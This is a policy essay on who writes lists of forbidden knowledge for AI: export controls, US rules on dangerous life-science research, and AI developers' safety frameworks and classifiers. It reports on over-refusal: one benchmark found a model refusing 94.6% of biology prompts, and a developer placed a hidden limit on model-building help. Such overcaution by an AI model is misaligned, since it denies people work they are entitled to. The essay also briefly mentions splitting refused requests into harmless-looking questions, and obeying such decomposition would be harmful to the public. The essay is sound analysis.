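# Who draws up lists of forbidden knowledge for AI, and on what authority

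## What a hazard list is and which three kinds bear on AI

A hazard list is a written rule that marks some knowledge as too dangerous to pass on freely. Governments have kept such lists for decades, in export law and in their policies on research with dangerous microbes. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing their own. All of these lists now affect what people can learn from AI, but they differ in who wrote them, whom they bind and what counts as dangerous.

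Suppose someone asks an AI model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question as an example of one that nobody can judge by its wording. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus that evades the immune system and has split a request the model would refuse into a series of harmless-looking questions.

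Three rules may bear on the researcher's question. If the model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a safety classifier (an automated system that decides whether a request or answer falls in a restricted category) checks the question first. Virology is among the restricted subjects. When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice of the switch, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Suppose the answer leads to a plan to test whether changes to the virus would let it escape a vaccine. A researcher who wants US federal money for the experiment must check the plan against the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which lists making an immunisation less effective as an outcome of concern. If the virus is on the US export-control list, sharing unpublished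 know-how for producing it with a colleague abroad, or with a foreign colleague in the same lab, may require a licence, whether the know-how came from a notebook or a model.

So one rule applies to the request, another to the experiment and a third to the recipient. A researcher can comply with any one of them and still break another.

### Hazardous knowledge and dual use

Hazardous knowledge is information or skill whose spread someone restricts because it could help a person cause grave harm. This definition leaves open whether the restriction is justified, because there is no agreed test for the danger itself. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents 542 test prompts on biology, counts the lack of a clear definition of "hazardous" information among the main obstacles to good safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the same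 complaint about both AI developers and policymakers.

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) tested 19 leading models on identical biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use. The most permissive model refused 0.1% of them and the strictest refused 94.6%. The developers therefore can't all be enforcing the same line, though these results don't show which of them is right.

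Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The clearest example, from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), is the live vaccine, because scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against in order to make it. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the term "dual-use" is too simple. In an interview with the physician and writer Céline Gounder (Gounder 2026, in *Anthropic report*), he prefers "multi-use", because the same biological research can serve civilian science and commerce, military defence, or attack.

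### Items, outcomes and capabilities

Only some hazard lists are literal lists, of organisms or machines. Others describe a result that nobody should bring about, or a level of help that a model should not give without safeguards. The form matters because each one leaves different things unrestricted.

The oldest method is to name items, such as pathogens, toxins, equipment or technologies. Such a list is easy to apply because a graduate student can look up whether a virus is on it, and two people who look will usually agree. But it misses any agent that nobody has listed, including one that a laboratory built last month, and it covers harmless work on listed items as well as dangerous work. Koblentz makes the second point about several biology projects that Anthropic flagged in September 2026. All of them concerned pathogens that circulate naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public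 health now, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own."

Lists of names are also rather poorly suited to knowledge. Wybitul observes that existing schemes mostly classify organisms and compounds, whereas an AI developer has to decide about pieces of know-how, some of which have many innocent uses and some few. Wybitul proposes that experts break each listed organism down into such pieces and rate each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since its schedules name the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) instead names types of pathogen data and sorts them into five tiers, according to how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities if a developer trained the model on it.

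A list of outcomes identifies research by what it could produce rather than by the agent it uses. The US research policy of July 2026 lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more transmissible, changing the range of hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct one. The agent can be almost any microorganism or toxin capable of causing harm. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens and towards the potential consequences of research. The main advantage of this approach is that the policy can cover organisms no official has heard of.

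The drawback is that someone has to predict, before the experiment, what it will probably do. Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and experts can disagree about that. They can also be surprised, so the U.S. Government requires a scientist whose work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

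There is some evidence of how practitioners read such wording, though it concerns the policy's 2024 predecessor. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants called the language "nebulous" and feared that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. The policy had not yet taken effect, so the workshop shows only what problems were expected by invited professionals who would have had to apply it.

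A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. It has no real counterpart in the older regimes. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The underlying measure is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it. Unlike the other forms, a capability threshold covers assistance that is dangerous as a whole even though no single fact in it appears on any list.

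A threshold describes a whole model, so it cannot determine whether to answer the vaccine researcher's question about surface proteins. For that, the developer needs separate rules written for the classifier. It is also hard to know when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would settle this. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the problem more sharply for OpenAI's threshold, which concerns help to "novice" actors. The wording could mean help that would enable one novice in ten thousand or help that would enable all of them, and these readings describe very different models.

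In practice people mix the forms. Marshall and colleagues sort biology by topic into a narrow set that models should withhold from nearly everyone, a wider set for verified scientists, and a broad set that models should always answer. They also add a tag for any prompt that involves a pathogen on the official lists. Anthropic's threshold names no organism, but its help page for users names whole subjects, such as virology and toxicology.

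### The three regimes

Export control laws can require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes the main list, for items with civilian as well as military uses, and the State Department keeps another for arms. The rules apply to whoever does the exporting, whether a company, a university or a single engineer. A listing means that the exporter may need a licence, depending on the destination and the recipient, not that the export is banned outright. The rules also cover knowledge. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency, DTSA, reproduces the legal definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A spoken sentence can qualify. Releasing such information to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export, called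 a deemed export.

Life-science research policy governs experiments, mostly through funding. The US executive branch wrote the current version on the President's order to replace earlier policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research expected to yield knowledge that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The new central category is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The policy applies to scientists who receive or seek federal funds, their institutions and the agencies that fund them. Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research, and they may fund work that might turn into it only after a review by an independent body. A breach can lead to the loss of current grants and of eligibility for new ones for up to five years. Laboratories without federal money are strongly encouraged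 to follow the same rules, and are warned that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for funding later. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern, so asking a model a question will rarely breach the policy, though acting on the answer in a laboratory might.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as potentially catastrophic and what it will do about them. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each company writes its framework for itself, but the measures also affect people outside the company. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds classifiers, tighter security and often trusted access, a programme that gives vetted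 users fewer restrictions than the public. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models only because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, and Gounder points out that no US law required the company to build its biology classifier. One company's list also applies only to its own products. In one case Gounder recounts, Claude refused a request from a group linked to a military research institute, and the group took the request to another AI model with weaker safeguards.

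### Authority, legitimacy and four questions

Authority is the legal or practical basis on which a rule binds someone. Legitimacy is a rule-maker's right to set the rule, based on grounds that those subject to it have reason to accept. People often treat the two as the same, which does little harm with a statute from an elected parliament, but a company can have one without the other when it sets rules.

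When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building advanced language models in a way that users could not see. Anthropic clearly had the authority to do this, because it runs the service and sets the terms of use. The limit's legitimacy was much more doubtful, because users have little reason to accept a rule whose operation is hidden from them, and this one affected work that Anthropic's competitors do. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from open-source researchers and also from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

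It is fair for a business to limit an ordinary product as it likes, since dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. A defender of the original rule could make the same argument, but it is weaker when there are fewer comparable models to switch to, and it doesn't address people who are affected without being customers, such as patients waiting for a drug. The apology settled only part of the complaint. Users can now see when the limit on language-model development applies, but the limit still stands and Anthropic still writes it.

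Four questions help separate such complaints: who takes part in writing the list, who can read it, who can challenge it, and how it changes. They apply equally to a government's list and a company's.

Taking part in drawing up a list can mean a vote, a public consultation or a phone call to a few specialists. When Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules in the summer of 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, but Anthropic chose the experts. Letting people read a list is awkward because an exact account of what is dangerous can help the wrong person. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle hidden biological hazards, publishes two paired examples and keeps the full set of 107 evaluations under restricted access.

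Contestability is the chance for an affected person to dispute a rule or its application and get a reasoned answer. A Fable user whose harmless request triggers a block can dispute it by pressing "Send feedback", and Anthropic uses such reports to make its safeguards more precise, but that is not the same as giving the user a reasoned answer.

Drift is the change in what a list covers over time. It can happen openly, through a new dated version, or through a shift in how people and classifiers interpret the same wording. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and anyone can compare them. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and in the company's own tests about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic mentioned no change to the capability threshold in its announcement.

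## How export control defines technology that may not be passed on

Under US export law, officials list items such as machine tools, viruses and programs rather than facts, and the law also covers the information someone would need to make those items. Whether an engineer may explain a process to a colleague abroad therefore depends on what the process produces and where the colleague is. This approach works reasonably well for blueprints but badly for AI models, because a model can generate instructions for making many listed items without being listed itself.

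### From a listed item to controlled information

The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, for fields such as electronics, computers and materials processing. Each category has five groups, lettered A to E: finished equipment, machinery for testing and production, materials, software, and technology. In entry 2A226, which covers a kind of industrial valve, the first 2 stands for materials processing, the A for finished equipment, and the second 2 for the reason for the control, nuclear non-proliferation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, the valve must have a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys, so the entry doesn't cover an ordinary steel valve with the same seal.

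BIS recognises 14 reasons for control. They include chemical and biological weapons, but also crime control and short supply, so a listing doesn't always mean that officials fear a catastrophe.

Information comes under control through the E groups, but an E entry usually covers only part of the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A general rule for the whole list, reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, limits control to technology "required" for a listed item. BIS defines this as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or characteristics in the entry. In its example, the list covers a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with production techniques A, B and C, but needs D and E as well to reach 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, so the manufacturer can share A, B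 and C without a licence under that entry, even though the faster product also depends on them. The test is a little like uplift, except that the baseline is a less capable product rather than a less informed person.

BIS's definition of technology uses "necessary", as the statute does, and the narrower word "required" comes in only with the general rule. Even a specialist can confuse the two words. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), writes that the regulations use "required" where the statute has "necessary".

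Controls also depend on whether the technology is for development, production or use. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology* explains to the laboratory's staff that development means everything before serial production, including design research, and that production runs from engineering to final testing. BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Since 2006, Commerce has insisted that an entry for "use" technology covers only information that serves all six, so operating instructions alone usually fall outside it.

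The State Department's munitions list calls controlled information "technical data" rather than "technology". Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology* notes that this term excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. BIS's proposed *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* also describes a structural difference. Information can count as technology under Commerce's rules without being subject to them, whereas State's rules cover all technical data by definition.

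Once an exporter has found the right entry, they check a chart that shows which countries require a licence for each reason for control. Most listed pathogens need a licence for any destination outside the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological items. The exporter must then consider the recipient and the purpose. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it in a weapon of mass destruction. The Commerce Department decides on licences with other departments, and a group called the Shield, which the State Department chairs, reviews the main chemical and biological cases.

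For a deemed export, the destination is the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A US laboratory that shows controlled technology to a visiting Malaysian postdoc is treated as exporting it to Malaysia, even if the technology never leaves the laboratory. US green card holders do not count as foreign persons. The rule applies to technology and source code, but not to compiled software.

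### How an entry gets onto the list

Many entries begin outside the United States. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states have joined, keeps common lists of dual-use goods and technologies and of conventional arms. The Australia Group, with 42 countries and the European Union, does the same for chemical and biological items. In both, a government proposes a change, officials and technical experts negotiate the wording in closed meetings, and the members adopt it only by consensus. The result isn't a treaty, so each government has to write the new entry into its own law and can decide for itself whether to grant each licence.

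Consensus gives every member a veto, including Russia in Wassenaar. China belongs to neither group. When agreement stalls, the United States can act alone or with a few partners. In September 2024, the Commerce Department added controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment without waiting for Wassenaar, and offered easier terms to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

The U.S. Commerce Department drafts the entry with the Defense, State and Energy departments. It also consults technical advisory committees, whose members come mostly from industry. Members can tell officials what a machine does or whether a foreign competitor already sells it, which officials often can't find out themselves. But members may also work for companies that the entry would restrict, or whose rivals it would hurt. The committees advise but have no vote, and parts of their meetings are closed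 to the public.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty of US agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect, though the department often invites comments anyway. The act does require a comment period when Commerce adds controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies. In November 2018 the department asked the public about 14 such fields, including artificial intelligence.

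The participants are therefore officials, engineers from affected companies and some academics. Others can submit comments during a comment period if they can follow the technical wording, but people who only want to learn from controlled information are not represented. Neither are the governments of most countries, although the entry limits their citizens' access as foreign persons.

Commerce has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that no entry covers yet (the Y stands for the relevant group letter). With the agreement of Defense and State, it can list an item there if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify control. The listing lapses after a year unless Commerce moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the period, which it can normally do only if the government has proposed the control to one of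 the international groups. In January 2020 Commerce used the category for software that trains neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial imagery. Mayer Brown suggests that it could do the same for advanced AI models once officials have decided which technical features concern them. A listing would at least give developers a common, published threshold.

### Model weights and remote access

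The only attempt to put general-purpose AI models on the list came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department published a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that dealt mostly with advanced chips but also created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The entry excluded published weights, and the government said it would also exempt unpublished models weaker than the best published ones.

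4E091 identified controlled models by the number of operations used to train them, not by what they could do. That number is easier to check than a model's capabilities but only roughly related to danger. The entry covered a model's weights but not its answers, so a developer could still serve foreign customers from computers in the United States.

Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule as a break with tradition because it required a licence for exports to any country, though it treated some countries differently. It was an interim final rule, so Commerce put it into force before taking comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the first control on model weights was introduced and set aside by executive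 decision within four months. Mayer Brown still described the rule as unenforced in June 2026.

BIS addressed remote use in three advisory opinions on cloud computing, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 in reply to companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. The 2009 opinion treats supplying computing capacity as a service, not an export. The 2011 opinion concludes that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that its customers put on its machines. Mayer Brown summarizes all three as holding that using software remotely is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on this position, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

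In the same month, however, Commerce sent Anthropic an order that treated access to the company's models over the internet as a controlled release. Mayer Brown calls this novel and points out that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. If BIS already had that power, the bill would be largely unnecessary. The argument has some force, though Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The firm also mentions a narrower reading, that Commerce was worried about the offensive cyber output of particular models and was not claiming control over AI models in general.

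### A chatbot's answer to a foreign engineer

Suppose a US company runs a chatbot on servers in Virginia, and an engineer in Malaysia asks it how to manufacture the nickel-lined valve in entry 2A226 and gets a detailed, correct answer.

The model's answer may be controlled technology, because the valve is on the list and a companion entry, 2E002, covers technology for producing it. But only the "required" part of that technology counts. Advice on welding a bellows seal that would work equally well for a steel valve is probably not covered, while steps that matter only because of the nickel lining probably are. The rules exclude information that is already published, but it is unclear how that exclusion applies to an answer that a model has put together from many published pieces. If the model has invented the crucial step, the information can hardly be necessary for producing anything, but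 the company can't know that without an expert to check.

A written exchange that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person is a release, and sending the technology from Virginia to Malaysia is an export in the ordinary sense. The advisory opinions protect the remote use of software when no technology is transferred, but here the answer itself may be the technology, so they help the company less than they seem to. Under the reasoning of the June 2026 order, the company would have needed a licence to let the engineer use the model at all, whatever the answer contained. If the engineer were on a student visa in Ohio, the same answer could be a deemed export.

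The hardest question is who exported the answer. Under the regulations, the exporter is the person who has the power to decide on and control the sending of the item out of the country. A model can't be that person. The company that runs it is the obvious candidate, but the company didn't choose the subject, and no employee saw the answer. The company could cite the 2011 opinion that a cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, but the comparison is weak because the company's system supplied the know-how in response to the engineer's question. If another firm had built the chatbot on top of the company's model, there would be two candidates. All three opinions predate chatbots that can write a manufacturing plan, so they don't settle who the exporter is. If instead an American user got the answer and emailed it to Malaysia, that user would plainly be the exporter.

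If there was an export, the company still has to work out whether it needed a licence. It probably did, because the valve is listed for nuclear reasons and Malaysia is outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the corresponding group of countries for nuclear goods. To apply such rules to every conversation, a developer would have to know each user's location and, for users in the United States, their nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic could not limit its model to US citizens when Commerce demanded it in June, and later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data.

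A separate rule applies even if the answer contains no controlled technology. US persons may not knowingly support certain weapons programmes abroad without a licence, and a service can count as support. Whether a company has broken the rule depends on what it knew, which is again hard to establish when software generates the answer.

### China's draft list

China has taken a more explicit position on remote access. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026), 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. An exporter needs a licence for a restricted technology, as Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* explains, and may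 not export a prohibited one.

The ministry's spokesperson gave examples in a question-and-answer text, 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The 14 proposed prohibitions include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code and technologies involving pathogenic microorganisms. The 26 proposed restrictions include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions would also cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

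Some of this is hazardous knowledge in the usual sense. The solar entries are harder to class as hazardous, although the spokesperson justified them by citing solar technology's use in space and defence. The spokesperson also promised that the ministries would remove technologies that are no longer advanced. That makes sense for a list that protects an industrial lead, but a method for writing malicious code may stay harmful long after it stops being advanced. Earlier AI entries in the catalogue also seem partly commercial. In August 2020 the ministry added technology for personalised recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

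The spokesperson's test for remote access was whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface does not. A company that installs the model on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The test answers the question that the US order reopened, at least for the model. The valve engineer's problem remains, because the exemption for remote access covers the model's technology but not other listed technology that an answer might contain.

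The drafting process looks rather like the American one. The ministries consulted research institutes, industry associations and major companies before publishing anything. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a blog post that predates the draft, reports closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, among others, since June. The public then had 30 days, until 15 November, to comment by email, fax or letter.

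Although the list was still a draft in early December 2026, since 16 October anyone who transfers or licenses a technology on it to a foreign party has had to register first. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. The AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). A previous revision went from draft to final text between December 2022 and December 2023. It cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

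## How life-science policy defines research of concern

US policy on life-science research defines research of concern by what an experiment might produce, whereas export control starts from a listed item and extends to the information needed to make it. The list of experimental results has stayed much the same for more than twenty years, but officials have changed which microbes it applies to and whether a match leads to a review or a ban.

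### Seven experiments and fifteen agents

The list goes back to a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 2004 the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* set out seven classes of "experiments of concern" with microbes. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
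- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen easier to transmit
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee offered these classes as examples of work that informed scientists should discuss before anyone did it, or at least before anyone published it in full. It didn't tie the classes to a fixed set of organisms, and it expected them to widen. A university's biosafety committee, which already reviewed genetic engineering, would look at a proposal first and send harder cases to a national committee. The National Academies wanted journals to police themselves and opposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. They argued that such categories were bound to be vague and would do more harm, by scaring scientists away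 from biodefence, than the occasional publication of a dangerous result would.

The U.S. government turned the idea into policy in March 2012, during a dispute over whether to publish two bird-flu experiments. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* defined dual use research of concern (DURC) as research "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences. The government adapted this definition from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the expert board that the 2004 committee had asked for.

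In practice, agencies had to look for DURC only among projects that involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, and that produced, aimed to produce or were likely to produce one of seven effects. These effects overlapped heavily with the 2004 classes but also included making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent from the list. Projects that met both conditions were then judged against the DURC definition. Officials checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found that a handful met the criteria, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

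A companion policy in 2014 required research institutions to carry out their own reviews. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a draft for public comment and received 38 responses in 60 days. Research institutions sent 20 of them, professional associations six and a citizens' group one. The other 11 came from individuals, eight of whom said they were researchers or scientists. Nearly all the responses came from those the policy would regulate.

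One respondent proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing all research that might have one of the seven effects. Two wanted the policy to cover computer experiments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) rejected both ideas for the time being, because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. It kept the 15 agents and limited the policy to research that "directly involves" them. Twelve years later the government dropped the agent list, but it imposed a funding ban instead of the review the respondent had suggested.

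### Pandemic pathogens and the 2024 merger

The list of 15 agents soon proved too short. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses, but neither MERS nor SARS was on the list. "Gain of function" is also a loose term. Gillum and colleagues point out that molecular biologists use it for routine ways of altering genes to see what the genes do, while in public debate it usually means making a pathogen more dangerous.

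To end the pause, the Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote a second definition, which followed a 2016 report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and had no agent list. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. It is "enhanced" if it results from an increase in a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Viruses found in nature don't count as enhanced, however dangerous they are, and the guidance also excludes surveillance and vaccine production. Agencies could fund work on an enhanced pathogen if it met eight principles, one of which was that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. The guidance did not bind the agencies, though the Department of Health and Human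 Services (HHS) adopted a framework based on it that December.

The U.S. government had one definition for misusable knowledge about named agents and another for pandemic pathogens of any kind. OSTP merged them in May 2024 after an interdepartmental review. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divides research into two categories, both of which lead to review rather than prohibition.

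Category 1 is the successor to the 2012 test. The agents now included all those whose possession the government already regulates, as well as the human pathogens in the highest risk group and most of those in the group below. A virus that nobody had yet classified could also qualify if it needed a laboratory at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two most secure levels. The seven effects became nine, partly because the policy split some old ones. The definition of DURC also loosened, from knowledge that someone could misuse directly to knowledge that someone could misuse with "no, or only minor, modification".

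Category 2 covers research expected to create or use a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy lowered the threshold from high virulence to moderate disease, and it counted weakening people's existing immunity as a form of enhancement, alongside increasing transmissibility or virulence. A senior official, normally at the level of an assistant secretary, had final authority over funding.

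The rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's policy, gave the rules an A minus and found them much clearer than the old guidance. Five months later, the biosafety officers at Gillum and colleagues' workshop called the same text nebulous. Both judgements can be right, because Lipsitch was comparing the policy with what came before, while the officers were working out how to apply it.

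### The 2025 order and the 2026 definition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for it. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might fall into its new category, dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF).

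The biosecurity organisation NTI welcomed parts of the order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought the order's wording was vague and so broad that it could stop fairly safe and useful studies.

The replacement took more than 14 months instead of four. OSTP approved it on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later. The U.S. Government now defines DGOF as work on a biological agent that "seeks" or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, or carries a "substantial risk" of doing so, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

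1. enhancing the harmful consequences of the agent, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules)
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of an immunisation against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it to evade detection
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of spreading it
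5. altering the hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The 2026 text repeats the 2012 list of effects, in many places word for word, but without the 15 agents. Its few cuts include an important one, the condition that disrupting immunity counts only if it has no "clinical or agricultural justification". A footnote says instead that the benefit of developing medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. The text also lacks the specific exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work in the 2017 and 2024 documents, though it says generally that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products.

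The societal consequences can affect public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under the definition, the negative effects also "could include an information hazard", so harm from what an experiment reveals can count as well as harm from the microbe.

A second category, potential DGOF, covers research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies can fund it after an outside review, but they can't fund DGOF at all. The boundary between the two is therefore the most important in the policy, and it is unclear. Scientists can tell roughly how likely an outcome must be to require a review, because the test is non-trivial likelihood, which the 2024 policy had used for "reasonably anticipated". But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk",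 so they can't tell how likely an outcome must be to rule out funding.

International research of concern is defined differently, mainly by where the research happens and who does it. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a designated country of concern, or research outside the United States by a designated institution or individual, however harmless the subject. Senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, must keep the list of these countries, institutions and people and review it at least once a year. The category also includes research that could reasonably pose a threat and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight. Agencies can fund this research after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work.

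### Attestations and the review body

The policy relies first on scientists classifying their own work. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. If it might be either, the researcher and a review committee at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include people from the local community but doesn't require it.

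The institution must then attest that someone has evaluated each proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct. It must also report its DGOF and potential DGOF work funded by other sources. Funding agencies check the attestations, look for cases that researchers and institutions have missed, and send the attestations to the White House budget office and a new review body.

The policy's "independent third-party review body" examines potential DGOF projects that an agency is considering for funding, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to go ahead. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' negative attestations each year. The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations every year.

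It is less certain how independent the review body will be. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include officials as well as outside experts. Intelligence, defence and law-enforcement agencies must have an opportunity to share information with it. The arrangement is still more independent than letting the agency that wants to fund a project review it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to create the body and 120 days to publish guidance, and kept projects already flagged as potential DGOF on hold until both were in place.

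OSTP also wrote this version, but the text mentions no public comment period and no role for the NSABB. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) held six regional listening sessions before writing that summer's separate draft policy on laboratory biosafety, and then took public comments until 19 October (NIH, 2026). The subject alone therefore can't explain the absence of a comment period, although a President's deadline may have left less room for one.

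### Computational work and AI

The 2014 rule left out research done entirely on a computer. The 2024 policy only encouraged institutions to oversee such research when it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin.

The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new agents, as long as no designated country, institution or person (an "entity of concern") takes part. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, the policy applies even if the idea came from a computer. Under the exemption, a scientist may use federal money to design such an agent but not to make it.

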